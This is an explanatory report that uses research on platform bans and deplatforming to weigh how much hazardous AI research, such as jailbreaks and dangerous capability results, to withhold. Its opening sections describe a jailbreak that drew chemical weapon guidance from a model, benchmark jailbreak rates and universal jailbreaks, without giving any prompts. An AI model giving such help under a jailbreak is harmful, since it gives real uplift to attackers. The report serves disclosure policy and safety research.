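# What research on online bans and takedowns implies for withholding hazardous AI research

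## What is restricted, and what a restriction can change

People who test AI systems sometimes produce results that could help someone else do harm. Such a result might be a working jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, or a dangerous capability result, which is a finding about what an AI system can do in an area such as weapons or cyberattack. The lab, conference or journal that controls publication then has to choose how much to release. Social media platforms and hosting companies have faced a related choice about speech for longer, and for about ten years researchers have measured what happens when those companies ban people, remove posts or cut off whole sites. The findings are mixed, and applying them to AI research requires some care about what each restriction acts on and what would count as success.

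Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe a real case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, had a jailbreak that worked on a model from SpaceXAI (then xAI). He emailed the company screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply. A researcher in that position has poor options. Some developers run bounty programmes, but their non-disclosure agreements can keep a finding secret indefinitely. Posting the jailbreak openly lets anyone use it until the developer blocks it, and keeping quiet leaves the flaw unfixed.

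### The finding and its layers

Some jailbreaks unlock much more than others. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put the same hazardous requests to eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), first plainly and then through eleven known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the jailbreaks weakened the models' safeguards, but most answers were still safe. Universal jailbreaks, which work across many sorts of harmful request, are more worrying. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found one in every system it tested, although for some models experts now need longer to find them.

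Dangerous capability results mostly come from deliberate tests by developers and government institutes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that several of them regularly publish the results in reports accompanying new models. Uplift studies are harder to do. They compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that running or publishing one on weapons could inadvertently break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often measure a harmless substitute instead, such as help with synthesising pharmaceuticals.

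Either sort of result can be divided into three layers. The first is the fact that the finding exists, the second is its general mechanism (the kind of weakness or ability involved), and the third is the operational detail that lets a reader carry it out, meaning exact prompts, code, model weights and protocols. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) similarly divides the risks of spreading true information. A data hazard comes from specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, an idea hazard from a general idea without the specifics, and an attention hazard from pointing at something potent even if it is already public. These hazards match the three layers only loosely, because Bostrom also thinks that merely showing a thing to be possible, which the first layer does, can encourage someone to replicate it.

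A recent case shows how much can depend on that layer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and even the exact timelines of discovery, presumably because how long a discovery took hints at how hard it is to repeat. Even without those details, the news was not harmless. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

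Other groups withheld more. Maple and colleagues published the broad categories of attack and the pooled results, but kept the prompts, templates and code for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This is *tiered access*, and workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured much the same split for models of AI risk. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, left out a single sensitive prompt. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can bring people with little bioscience training up to expert level or beyond on some tasks. The researchers acknowledged that reporting this is an attention hazard, but they published aggregate results without instructions because they thought concealment would slow the work on safeguards.

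All of these are forms of *withholding*, which means keeping all or part of a result from the public, temporarily or permanently. An *embargo* is withholding with an end date. Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or a deadline.

### Removing what is public, withholding what is not

A *ban* excludes a person or a whole community from a platform. A *takedown* removes particular content, files or a whole site that had been public. Researchers use *deplatforming* more loosely. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) uses it for the removal, ban or suspension of a user from a social media platform, while *No Easy Way Out* (2023) applies it to a campaign in which internet companies withdrew services from the extremist forum Kiwi Farms. In this report, it covers both bans and the withdrawal of hosting or other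 services.

A ban restricts a speaker, who keeps their knowledge, may keep many of their followers, and can start again elsewhere. A takedown removes material that other people may already have copied. Withholding happens before there is an audience to migrate or a public copy to remove, and often before outsiders know that anything is missing, so it appears to be the stronger tool. It is also easier to undo, because a lab can publish withheld work later, but nobody can recall a published result. Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision as irreversible for this reason.

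Withholding is far harder to study than a ban. After a ban, a researcher can compare the number of posts in the months before and after it. A withheld jailbreak was never public, so the researcher would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if somebody had published it, and there is no data on that.

### Four things that can happen

A restriction produces a *reduction* if harmful activity falls and no increase elsewhere makes up for the fall. People want this outcome and claim it more readily than any other.

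*Delay* means that the same activity or knowledge still arrives, but later. For a technical flaw, delay may be all a restriction needs to achieve, as long as defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI gave early warning as a reason for hunting for cryptographic weaknesses, and both now plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

*Displacement* is activity that stops in one place and resumes in another. Criminologists studied it long before anyone studied platforms. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Studies of bans mostly look for a change of place. With jailbreaks, target and method probably matter more, because an attacker refused by one model can try another, or use a published technique instead of the withheld one. FAR.AI, a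 non-profit that tests AI safeguards, compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the estimated cost of reliably breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. Withholding a jailbreak for the most resistant model therefore does little to stop an attacker who is willing to use the least resistant one.

Displacement can still leave things better than before if the activity that resumes is smaller or less damaging, but it can also leave them worse. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work on bans as finding that there were fewer posts about the banned people and communities, but that the remaining content became more harmful, often on alternative sites.

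The last possibility is *backfire*, in which suppression leaves the material better known, more widely copied or more harmful than if everyone had left it alone. The extra attention alone is called the Streisand effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He adds that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. This risk matters more for weapons than for memoirs. A result that a lab keeps entirely to itself cannot attract attention this way, because nobody knows it is being withheld, but an announcement that a secret exists can.

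### Counting the net change

The net reduction is the decrease at the source minus the amount displaced elsewhere. In the policing centre's example, crimes fall by 100 in one area and rise by 50 in another, so the net reduction is 50.

The subtraction can change the conclusion, as in this invented example. A large platform bans a hateful community whose members also post on a smaller forum and in some chat channels.

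| Posts per week | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | 10,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 |
| Smaller forum | 1,500 | 7,000 | +5,500 |
| Chat channels | 500 | 2,500 | +2,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 11,500 | −500 |

The platform can truthfully announce an 80% fall. The total has dropped by about 4%.

Even that 4% might have nothing to do with the ban, since activity may have been rising or falling anyway. Crime researchers deal with this by adding a comparison area that the intervention did not touch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the total net effect as

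$$TNE = \left[R_b\frac{C_a}{C_b} - R_a\right] + \left[D_b\frac{C_a}{C_b} - D_a\right]$$

where *R* is the count at the source, *D* the count in the places where activity might go, *C* the count in the comparison area, and the subscripts *b* and *a* mean before and after. The ratio $C_a/C_b$ estimates what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose that similar communities, which nobody banned, posted 10% less over the same weeks. Then the large platform would have had 9,000 posts anyway, so the ban removed 7,000 of them. The other two places would have had 1,800 and in fact had 9,500, a gain of 7,700. The total net effect is −700, so the ban went along with 700 *more* posts a week than the trend would have produced.

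Full displacement is not the natural assumption. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that displacement of crime is the exception, and that where it occurs it is usually smaller than the gain. A 2008 review found that places near the target improve as often as crime is displaced. When they improve, the "gain elsewhere" is negative and the source figures understate the benefit. Displacement is harder to measure online, because researchers have to guess where people went, while a police analyst can check the neighbouring streets. Ribeiro and colleagues complain that earlier studies had not covered all the places people might have gone.

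The same subtraction applies in principle to a withheld result, although nobody has the numbers to do it. The loss at the source is the number of attackers who would have learned the method from the publication. The gain elsewhere is the number who get it from a leak, work it out themselves, or find an equally good substitute.

### Fewer readers, or no capable attacker

Posts, the unit used so far, may be the wrong thing to count. Suppose that in the invented case about 200 people saw each post on the large platform and about 20 saw each post elsewhere. Weekly views then fall 71%, from 2,040,000 to 590,000, although the number of posts hardly changes. If the aim is to shrink *reach*, meaning how many people see or obtain the material, this ban did well. Judging this requires totals and averages that include people who only watch or read. Ribeiro and colleagues also fault earlier studies for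 counting likes and posts but not views.

Now suppose the material is a working method for causing serious harm, and five people in the original audience have both the skill and the wish to use it. If all five follow it to the smaller forum, the danger is unchanged even though reach has fallen by 71%. This is plausible because restrictions put off *casual users*, who give up when access becomes harder, while *committed users* keep looking, and a person planning an attack is more likely to be committed. Five people have almost no effect on an average over half a million views, so a study can be excellent evidence on the first aim and provide almost none on the second.

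The second aim, that no capable attacker should get the material, needs narrower evidence about who still obtained it, what they could do with it, and whether they would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Publication makes the most difference to these attackers, because less skilled ones cannot use the finding and more skilled ones could have produced it themselves. The width of the zone depends on the layer released, since ready-made code brings in attackers who could never have built anything from a description of the mechanism. Maple and colleagues were pursuing this second aim when they judged their materials by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one.

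Findings about speech may not carry over to technical knowledge at all. Reducing the audience for abuse is a gain in itself, whereas a single copy of a working method may be enough to cause harm. Developers can fix some technical flaws, after which the withheld detail loses most of its value to an attacker, but abusive speech has no equivalent fix. Maple and colleagues point out that open-weight models can't be patched centrally. Someone else may also find a withheld result independently (*rediscovery*). Anthropic and OpenAI reached their cryptographic findings separately, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Shevlane and Dafoe objected in 2020 that people arguing about AI publication had borrowed conclusions from software security without checking that the same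 conditions held. Applying research on social media bans to AI publication could easily repeat that mistake.

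## Before-and-after studies of bans on large platforms

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which volunteers run and the company can close. In the summer of 2015, it closed two of them under a new anti-harassment policy. The larger, r/fatpeoplehate, had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule photographs of overweight people. The other, r/CoonTown, was a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. Reddit left the members' accounts open, so outsiders could compare what the same people wrote before and after the closures. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison using the site's posts from all of 2015. Ribeiro and colleagues call it perhaps the first major study of deplatforming.

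Simply comparing the months before and after the ban would have been misleading. On 2 July, three weeks after r/fatpeoplehate closed, Reddit fired an employee whom some volunteer moderators relied on, and 2,278 subreddits shut down in protest. Activity fell across the site, including among people who had never posted in either forum, so anyone who counted only the posts of former r/fatpeoplehate members would have attributed this wider decline to the ban.

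### Matches, differences and trends

Reddit did not choose at random which hateful forums to close, so Chandrasekharan and colleagues built a comparison group by *matching*. They listed the 200 surviving subreddits where members of the banned forums posted most often, and took the other people who posted there as candidates. They then paired each member of a banned forum with the candidate most similar in account age, number of posts and karma (the score other users had given their comments).

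| Group | Stopped posting | Deleted account |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members (22,211) | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matches | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members (3,347) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matches | 15.7% | 13.4% |

About half of the r/fatpeoplehate members who stopped posting after the ban would probably have stopped anyway. Some may also have stayed on Reddit under new accounts, since anyone could open one. Members who kept using their accounts posted about as much as the comparison users matched to them.

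To see how their language changed, the researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the banned group:

$$\text{effect} = (T_a - T_b) - (C_a - C_b)$$

Here *T* is the average for members of the banned forum, *C* is the average for their matches, and *b* and *a* again mean before and after. Any constant difference between the groups cancels out, as does anything that affected both equally, such as the July protest. The result is the effect of the ban only if the two averages would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can verify that, but a researcher can check whether they moved in parallel before the ban.

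To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to find the 100 words most characteristic of each forum, then kept the ones that people mostly used hatefully (18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown). Before the ban, r/fatpeoplehate members used about 13 more of these words per 10,000 than their matches did. Afterwards they used about one more, so the gap shrank by 91%. For r/CoonTown, the gap shrank from 40 to 8, or 81%. With all 100 words included, the gaps shrank by 82% and 59% respectively.

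The hatred might simply have moved to other subreddits. Former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting in 1,201 of them, and former r/CoonTown members in 275. There weren't enough similar subreddits to match these with, so the researchers used an *interrupted time series*, which projects a community's own earlier trend forward and looks for a departure from it. The usual regression is

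$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 P_t + \epsilon_t$$

where *t* counts the days, *D* is 0 before the ban and 1 after it, and *P* is the number of days since the ban. A sudden jump shows up in $\beta_2$ and a change of slope in $\beta_3$. The method needs no comparison group, but without one it cannot separate the ban from anything else that happened in the same week. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant change in hate speech in the receiving subreddits, either from the migrants or from the people already there.

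Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, object that the analysis behind the falls of 81% and 91% did not exclude the banned forums, so it mixes the removal of those forums with any change in behaviour. Someone who used slurs only in r/CoonTown would appear to have stopped using them, even if their behaviour elsewhere had not changed. Given the flat trend in the receiving subreddits, most of the hate speech probably disappeared along with its forum and did not resurface elsewhere on Reddit. That is still a success for the platform, but it took some policing. Members founded copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2 just after the ban, and Reddit banned those too or they died out within weeks.

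### The Great Ban of 2020

On 29 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed 16,828 regular commenters from 15 of the most popular closed subreddits. They scored their comments on the rest of Reddit for seven months before and after the ban, using Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Di Lizia and Shevchenko also apply their complaint about banned forums to this study, but here it is mistaken. After the ban, 15.6% of the commenters did not post again during the study period. The rest became 6.6% less toxic on average.

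Neither figure comes with a comparison group, and the 2015 data show how much difference having one can make. Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared 189,000 people who had commented in any of 112 banned forums early in 2020 with users of the rest of Reddit. The two groups left the site at the same rate, so most of the 15.6% may be ordinary turnover, though Cima and colleagues' regulars are a narrower group. The people who had done the largest share of their commenting in banned forums wrote 5% to 10% more elsewhere after the ban, an increase that came from users of the left-wing forums.

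Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that people who had used the banned forums posted about 20% fewer slurs per comment elsewhere on Reddit after the bans. Most of the fall remained when they compared people within the same discussion, so moving to politer forums explains little of it. They found no such fall among users of similar-sized forums that Reddit had left open. However, the fall was about as large for occasional visitors to the banned forums as for devotees, although one would expect devotees to change most if losing the forum was the cause. They suggest that whether someone was exposed to a forum matters more than how much. A 20% fall in slurs is compatible with a 6.6% fall in toxicity, because toxicity scores include ordinary insults and swearing.

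Cima and colleagues also found that the toxicity scores of about 5% of users rose by more than 0.1, which the paper describes as an increase of over 70% on their pre-ban level. That percentage is relative to the whole group's median score, 0.137, not each user's own starting score. Among users whose scores moved by more than 0.25, increases greatly outweighed decreases in 11 of the 15 forums. Part of that imbalance arises because a score cannot go below zero and most users started too low to fall by 0.25. Some users' scores would also have risen over any seven months, even without a ban. There may well be users who became more toxic out of resentment at the ban, but their number can't be determined without a comparison group.

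### Banning people and networks

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter's bans of three people with very large followings: the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. They collected more than 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban. Posts about the three men fell by 92% on average, and the number of people mentioning them for the first time fell by 90%. Their supporters tweeted about 13% less, and the toxicity of those tweets fell by about 6%.

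Some of the 92% drop follows from how Twitter works, since a banned account's tweets vanish and nobody can reply to them or retweet them. To rule out a general decline, the researchers tracked mentions of three accounts with similar rhetoric that Twitter had not banned, such as the Drudge Report. They call this a best-effort control because nobody is an exact match for Alex Jones. The drop in supporters' activity is weaker evidence of the bans' effect. An account counted as a supporter only if it had posted about the banned man at least ten times before the ban, and people selected for being active before a given date tend to be less active after it anyway.

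*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined six operations in which Facebook removed known members of hate organisations, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on the organisations' audiences. On average, these people consumed and produced less hateful content. Those closest to the core members showed signs of backlash in the short term, which fits the idea that committed users react differently from casual ones. Both researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so they could measure what people consumed as well as what they posted, which outsiders rarely can. However, they were also assessing their employer's policy.

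Twitter's mass removals after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 are harder to interpret. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied data on more than 500,000 users. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol* reports that they found the removals reduced misinformation on the platform. But an election dispute was also ending that month, and public attention had turned to the riot. Ribeiro and colleagues use Trump's suspension as their example of this difficulty, since both the suspension and the attack would have affected how much attention he received afterwards.

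### Attention beyond the banning platform

Posts about Jones on Twitter may have fallen because his audience followed him elsewhere. To account for this possibility, Ribeiro and colleagues measured Google searches for banned people and visits to their Wikipedia pages, which reflect interest from any platform. They searched Reddit for headlines about people being banned from platforms, confirmed each ban in news reports, and ended up with 165 bans of 101 people on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021.

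The researchers compared each banned person with others whom platforms had not yet banned but later would, because ordinary celebrities would make poor matches for professional provocateurs. In the year before a ban, attention to the two groups moved in parallel until a spike in the final month. Attention rose again in the month of the ban and then declined. After twelve months it was 63% lower on Google than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). The two measures are not fully independent, because many Wikipedia readers arrive through Google.

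Whatever provoked a ban may also have changed how much attention the person got. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because controversy normally attracts attention, so the ban must have reduced it by at least as much as they measured. That is reasonable for most cases, but someone can also lose allies and invitations over a scandal, and then attention would have fallen without any ban.

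The study found no significant difference between the effects of temporary and permanent bans on attention, and suggests that platforms consider temporary ones. But the evidence that the two are equivalent is weak. On Google, the confidence interval runs from temporary bans leaving about half as much attention as permanent ones to leaving more than twice as much. There is better evidence that bans had a stronger effect on people who had been most popular a year earlier. People banned over misinformation or platform manipulation also lost more attention, although only 23 of the bans were of that kind.

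This is the best evidence so far that a ban can shrink someone's reach across the whole internet, but it mostly concerns casual interest. A devoted follower who has subscribed to a newsletter or bookmarked a site has little need to search for the person's name. Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that bans work best on people who come across an influencer by chance, and less well on those who go looking. They contrast their result with research on the shutdown of Parler, a social network whose audience was already dedicated. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) is part of that research. If the conjecture is right, a 63% fall in searches implies very little about how many determined people a restriction stops.

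### Quarantines, and a way out

Reddit can also *quarantine* a subreddit. The forum stays open, but it disappears from search results and the home page, and visitors have to log in and click past a warning. Unlike tiered access, quarantine lets in anyone who takes these steps.

Quarantines seem to deter newcomers more than they change how members behave. Ribeiro and colleagues report that earlier studies found less activity, especially fewer newcomers, but no lasting fall in toxicity, racism or misogyny. Findings on r/The_Donald, which Reddit quarantined and later banned, are less consistent. According to Cima and colleagues, one team found that activity and toxicity fell while political polarization grew and the news members shared became less factual. Two other teams found no meaningful change in racist or misogynistic comments.

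*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) compared bans and quarantines by measuring activity on r/exredpill, a support forum for people leaving the "manosphere", a group of anti-feminist online movements. Reddit quarantined three manosphere forums and later banned two of them, r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW in 2021. The researchers used 48 other subreddits with similar users to forecast how active r/exredpill would otherwise have been, then compared the forecast with actual activity over the following 120 days. Activity was 88% above the forecast after the r/Braincels ban and 65% above it after the r/MGTOW ban. The Capitol attack, by comparison, raised activity by 34%.

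Far fewer people crossed over, with the bans bringing an estimated 46 extra users from r/Braincels and 21 from r/MGTOW, out of roughly 50,000 and 123,000 people in the data. These users cannot account for much of the extra activity. After the r/MGTOW ban, activity jumped by about 86 posts a day, which adds up to several thousand over the period even after allowing for the jump's decline. People who kept posting in the recovery forum averaged about 13 posts each in 120 days, so 21 of them would have written a few hundred at most. The jump shrank by 0.6 posts a day, and at that rate would have disappeared after about 142 days.

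Russo and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they omit people who only read the forum or who changed their usernames. They also checked whether angry members had come to disrupt the forum, and found that 94% of a random sample of 200 comments by newcomers and migrants contained neither manosphere views nor attacks on the community. The bans probably helped some people leave, but the number who can be counted is small.

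The quarantines had no clear effect. Activity in r/exredpill was 15% above the forecast after the first quarantine and 39% above after the second, but neither rise was statistically significant. The second estimate is larger than the one for the Capitol attack, so a moderate effect remains possible, and the results do not show that only bans work.

### What the counts leave out

Most of these studies cover only one platform. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledged that some members had regrouped on a rival site, Voat, and that Reddit's action "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful". The BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech* reported a warning at the time from the social media researcher Whitney Phillips that studies of a single platform can create a false sense of security. Di Lizia and Shevchenko doubt that many people moved to other sites to use slurs in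 2020, since the most affected users were more active on Reddit than before, but they had no data from other sites. Other researchers have tracked banned users across platforms, with mixed results.

Private channels are even harder to study. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many banned users move to less public services such as Telegram, where researchers struggle to follow them. A file shared in a closed chat group does not show up in data on Google searches, Wikipedia visits or Reddit comments. This gap in the data matters little if the aim is to reduce reach, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to keep a working jailbreak from capable attackers.

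Platforms also tend to ban conspicuous offenders, often just after a public controversy. Matching and difference-in-differences help estimate how a ban affected those people, but they cannot show what would happen if a platform banned milder or more obscure offenders. This limit is especially clear in Ribeiro and colleagues' method, which includes only people whom a platform eventually banned, even in the comparison group. Chandrasekharan and colleagues likewise limited their recommendation to bans "narrowly applied to small, specific groups".

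Finally, these studies use posts, slurs and searches as proxies for harm. None of them measured threats carried out or attacks prevented. In most of this research, someone who stopped posting because they had moved on to planning an attack would count as a success for the ban.

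## Studies that follow banned users to other sites

Some banned communities move as a group, which makes them easier for researchers to follow. After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, the forum's moderators built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it in pinned posts. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members from posting, and they left for the new site four months before the formal ban. Reddit banned r/Incels, a manosphere forum for self-described "involuntary celibates", in November 2017, only two weeks after quarantining it. A core member then set up incels.co.

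Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared each subreddit in the 120 days before its move with the new site in the 120 days after. They fitted an interrupted time series model to the daily counts and left out the 15 days on either side of the move, partly because many members picked new usernames and would have looked like newcomers. The last column below divides each estimated drop by the level the earlier trend had reached on the day of the move.

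| Daily count | Level at the move | Drop | Drop in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald: newcomers | 215 | 78 | 36% |
| The_Donald: active users | 7,593 | 4,774 | 63% |
| The_Donald: posts | 26,650 | 14,416 | 54% |
| Incels: newcomers | 225 | 215 | 96% |
| Incels: active users | 960 | 777 | 81% |
| Incels: posts | 4,840 | 2,651 | 55% |

The average member posted more per day on the new sites than on Reddit, mainly because less active people dropped out. The researchers found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both r/The_Donald and its successor, and 286 that did so for Incels. These people had already been prolific on Reddit, averaging 127 posts each in r/The_Donald, compared with 37 for all users there. After moving, they typically posted less than before, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels.

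After the move, the most active quarter of The_Donald's users cut their posting to about 25% of its earlier level, while the least active quarter doubled theirs. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the move had not energised a dedicated core. Some of this pattern would appear even without a move, because users grouped by unusually high or low activity tend to return towards their average. The same applies to the Twitter supporters whom Jhaver and colleagues selected for their past activity.

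### Smaller and, in one case, nastier

The researchers measured toxicity by using Google's Perspective software to score posts that mentioned a community's favourite targets (leftists for The_Donald, women for Incels). The share of these posts rated toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points in The_Donald, or 42% of its earlier average, and then slowly declined. Members also used words like "we" and "us" about a third more, which the researchers read as stronger identification with the group. Words like "they" became rarer at first and then more common. Among the members matched by username, the toxic share rose by 32%, so the change was not only due to milder people staying behind. The killing of George Floyd late in the period increased activity on thedonald.win, but these results held when the researchers excluded the weeks after it.

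Incels changed much less. Neither their toxicity nor their use of these pronouns changed significantly, although the matched members used about 10% more hostile words. With only 286 matched members, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in toxicity.

For The_Donald, if posts fell by about 54% and the toxic share of posts about the group's targets rose by 42%, then toxic posts about those targets fell by roughly a third, assuming the same share of posts mentioned the targets as before. That share probably fell, because the words for the targets became rarer. Fewer toxic posts may not mean less harm, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they don't know how to weigh a smaller community against a more extreme one.

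The researchers followed each community to only one official destination, so the drops also leave out anyone who went elsewhere. r/Braincels, for example, reportedly became popular on Reddit after r/Incels closed. The net reduction was probably smaller than the table shows, especially for Incels. The researchers still advise platforms to ban early, because a ban slows a community's growth and an earlier ban leaves fewer members to move.

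### Members who stay on both sites

People who join a new site can also keep posting on the old one. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, studied former members of the banned subreddits r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a trans-exclusionary feminist forum whose members moved to ovarit.com. They found 1,478 people who posted on both Reddit and the new site after the bans. They paired each with a member who had behaved similarly before the ban but, judging by usernames, stayed only on Reddit.

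People active on both sites and their matches all became more toxic on Reddit afterwards, unlike the regulars of the 15 subreddits that Cima and colleagues followed after the Great Ban. But toxicity rose more among the people active on both sites. For The_Donald, it rose by 68%, which was 23% more than among their matches. The difference was 41% for GenderCritical and 20% for Incels. The gap for The_Donald kept widening, by about 2% a week for toxicity and 6% a week for the share of posts in subreddits similar to the banned one.

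The results for the other two communities were less clear. For Incels, the toxicity gap did not clearly widen over time, perhaps because everyone could carry on as before in r/Braincels. GenderCritical's members showed no clear difference in how much they used similar subreddits. Russo and colleagues suggest that these members had nowhere on Reddit to regroup, because the company had closed related forums on the same day. If so, banning related communities at the same time may prevent some of the displacement that follows banning only one.

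Russo and colleagues interpret the differences as an effect of taking part in the new sites. The timing is consistent with this, since 84% of these people first posted there between weeks 8 and 12, and the gap on Reddit began to grow faster after about week 8. But people chose whether to join, so someone who grew angrier in the months after the ban might have become ruder on Reddit and joined the new site because of that anger. Matching on behaviour before the ban cannot rule that out. The group is also small. In The_Donald's case it was 1,016 people, under 2% of the roughly 61,600 regular posters in the data, although this leaves out people who changed their usernames.

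### Parler's audience went elsewhere

Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the Capitol. In a 2023 study of Parler, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used data from the market research company Nielsen, which pays panel members to let software record the sites and apps they visit. The researchers could therefore see visits to Parler and ten other lightly moderated services, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram, even when the visitor posted nothing.

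Overall use of these services rose while Parler was offline, but news about the Capitol attack could explain the increase. The researchers therefore compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used the other services but barely used Parler.

| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
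| Other fringe services | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe services together | No significant change | No significant change |

The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, which took part in the study, describes the loss as almost exactly offset. That slightly overstates the result, because a statistically insignificant net change among 344 Parler users is consistent with a modest fall or rise. The measure also records only whether someone visited on a given day, so a person who replaced an hour on Parler with five minutes on Rumble would count as unchanged. Still, the shutdown clearly did not drive most of these users away from sites like Parler.

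This may be partly because people told each other where to go. *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot*, from TRAILS, a research institute based at the University of Maryland, summarizes work by Cody Buntain and colleagues on the same weeks. Supporters of the riot who expected bans posted directions to other sites before they lost their accounts. Gab gained the most attention, and hate speech there rose well above its level in earlier months.

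### What Voat's records can show

Voat, a barely moderated copy of Reddit, ran from 2014 to 2020, and several communities moved there after Reddit banned them. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the matching Voat forums for 90 days before and after each ban. The total rose from 180 to 46,750 in FatPeopleHate, from 3,727 to 36,051 in GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, and from 369 to 2,048 in the smaller CringeAnarchy.

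Multiples like these mostly reflect how quiet the Voat forums had been, and they do not measure how much of the lost Reddit activity came back. CringeAnarchy's activity on Voat had also begun to rise shortly before its ban. Ahmed did not match users across the two sites, so the counts cannot show that any particular person moved.

Looking for people who announce that they have moved is a poor way to track them. In the FatPeopleHate forum, the share of posts and comments about moving between sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6% after the ban, though the number rose from about 7 to about 260 because the forum had grown so much. Only a fifth of what Ahmed's software flagged as talk about moving was really about that, and the software missed 87% of the genuine cases, so the estimates rest on 609 records that one person coded by hand.

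The newcomers may have changed Voat for people who had nothing to do with the bans. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) examined six general-interest forums there, including ones for gaming and funny pictures. The forums' average toxicity score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 by mid-2018, while the score for Reddit's r/funny stayed flat. In a typical month, only 2% to 6% of newcomers became well connected in these forums, so Tomašević and colleagues attribute the change to the number of newcomers, not to newcomers taking over central positions.

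The researchers call their results descriptive, and they are right to, because toxicity rose gradually, without consistent jumps at the ban dates, and a site with almost no rules would attract abusive people anyway. Most of the first wave of users also didn't stay. The six forums had 11,267 active users in July 2015, just after the FatPeopleHate ban, and later settled at 2,000 to 3,000. If the bans did make these forums worse, the harm fell on bystanders whom a study of Reddit would not count.

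### MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

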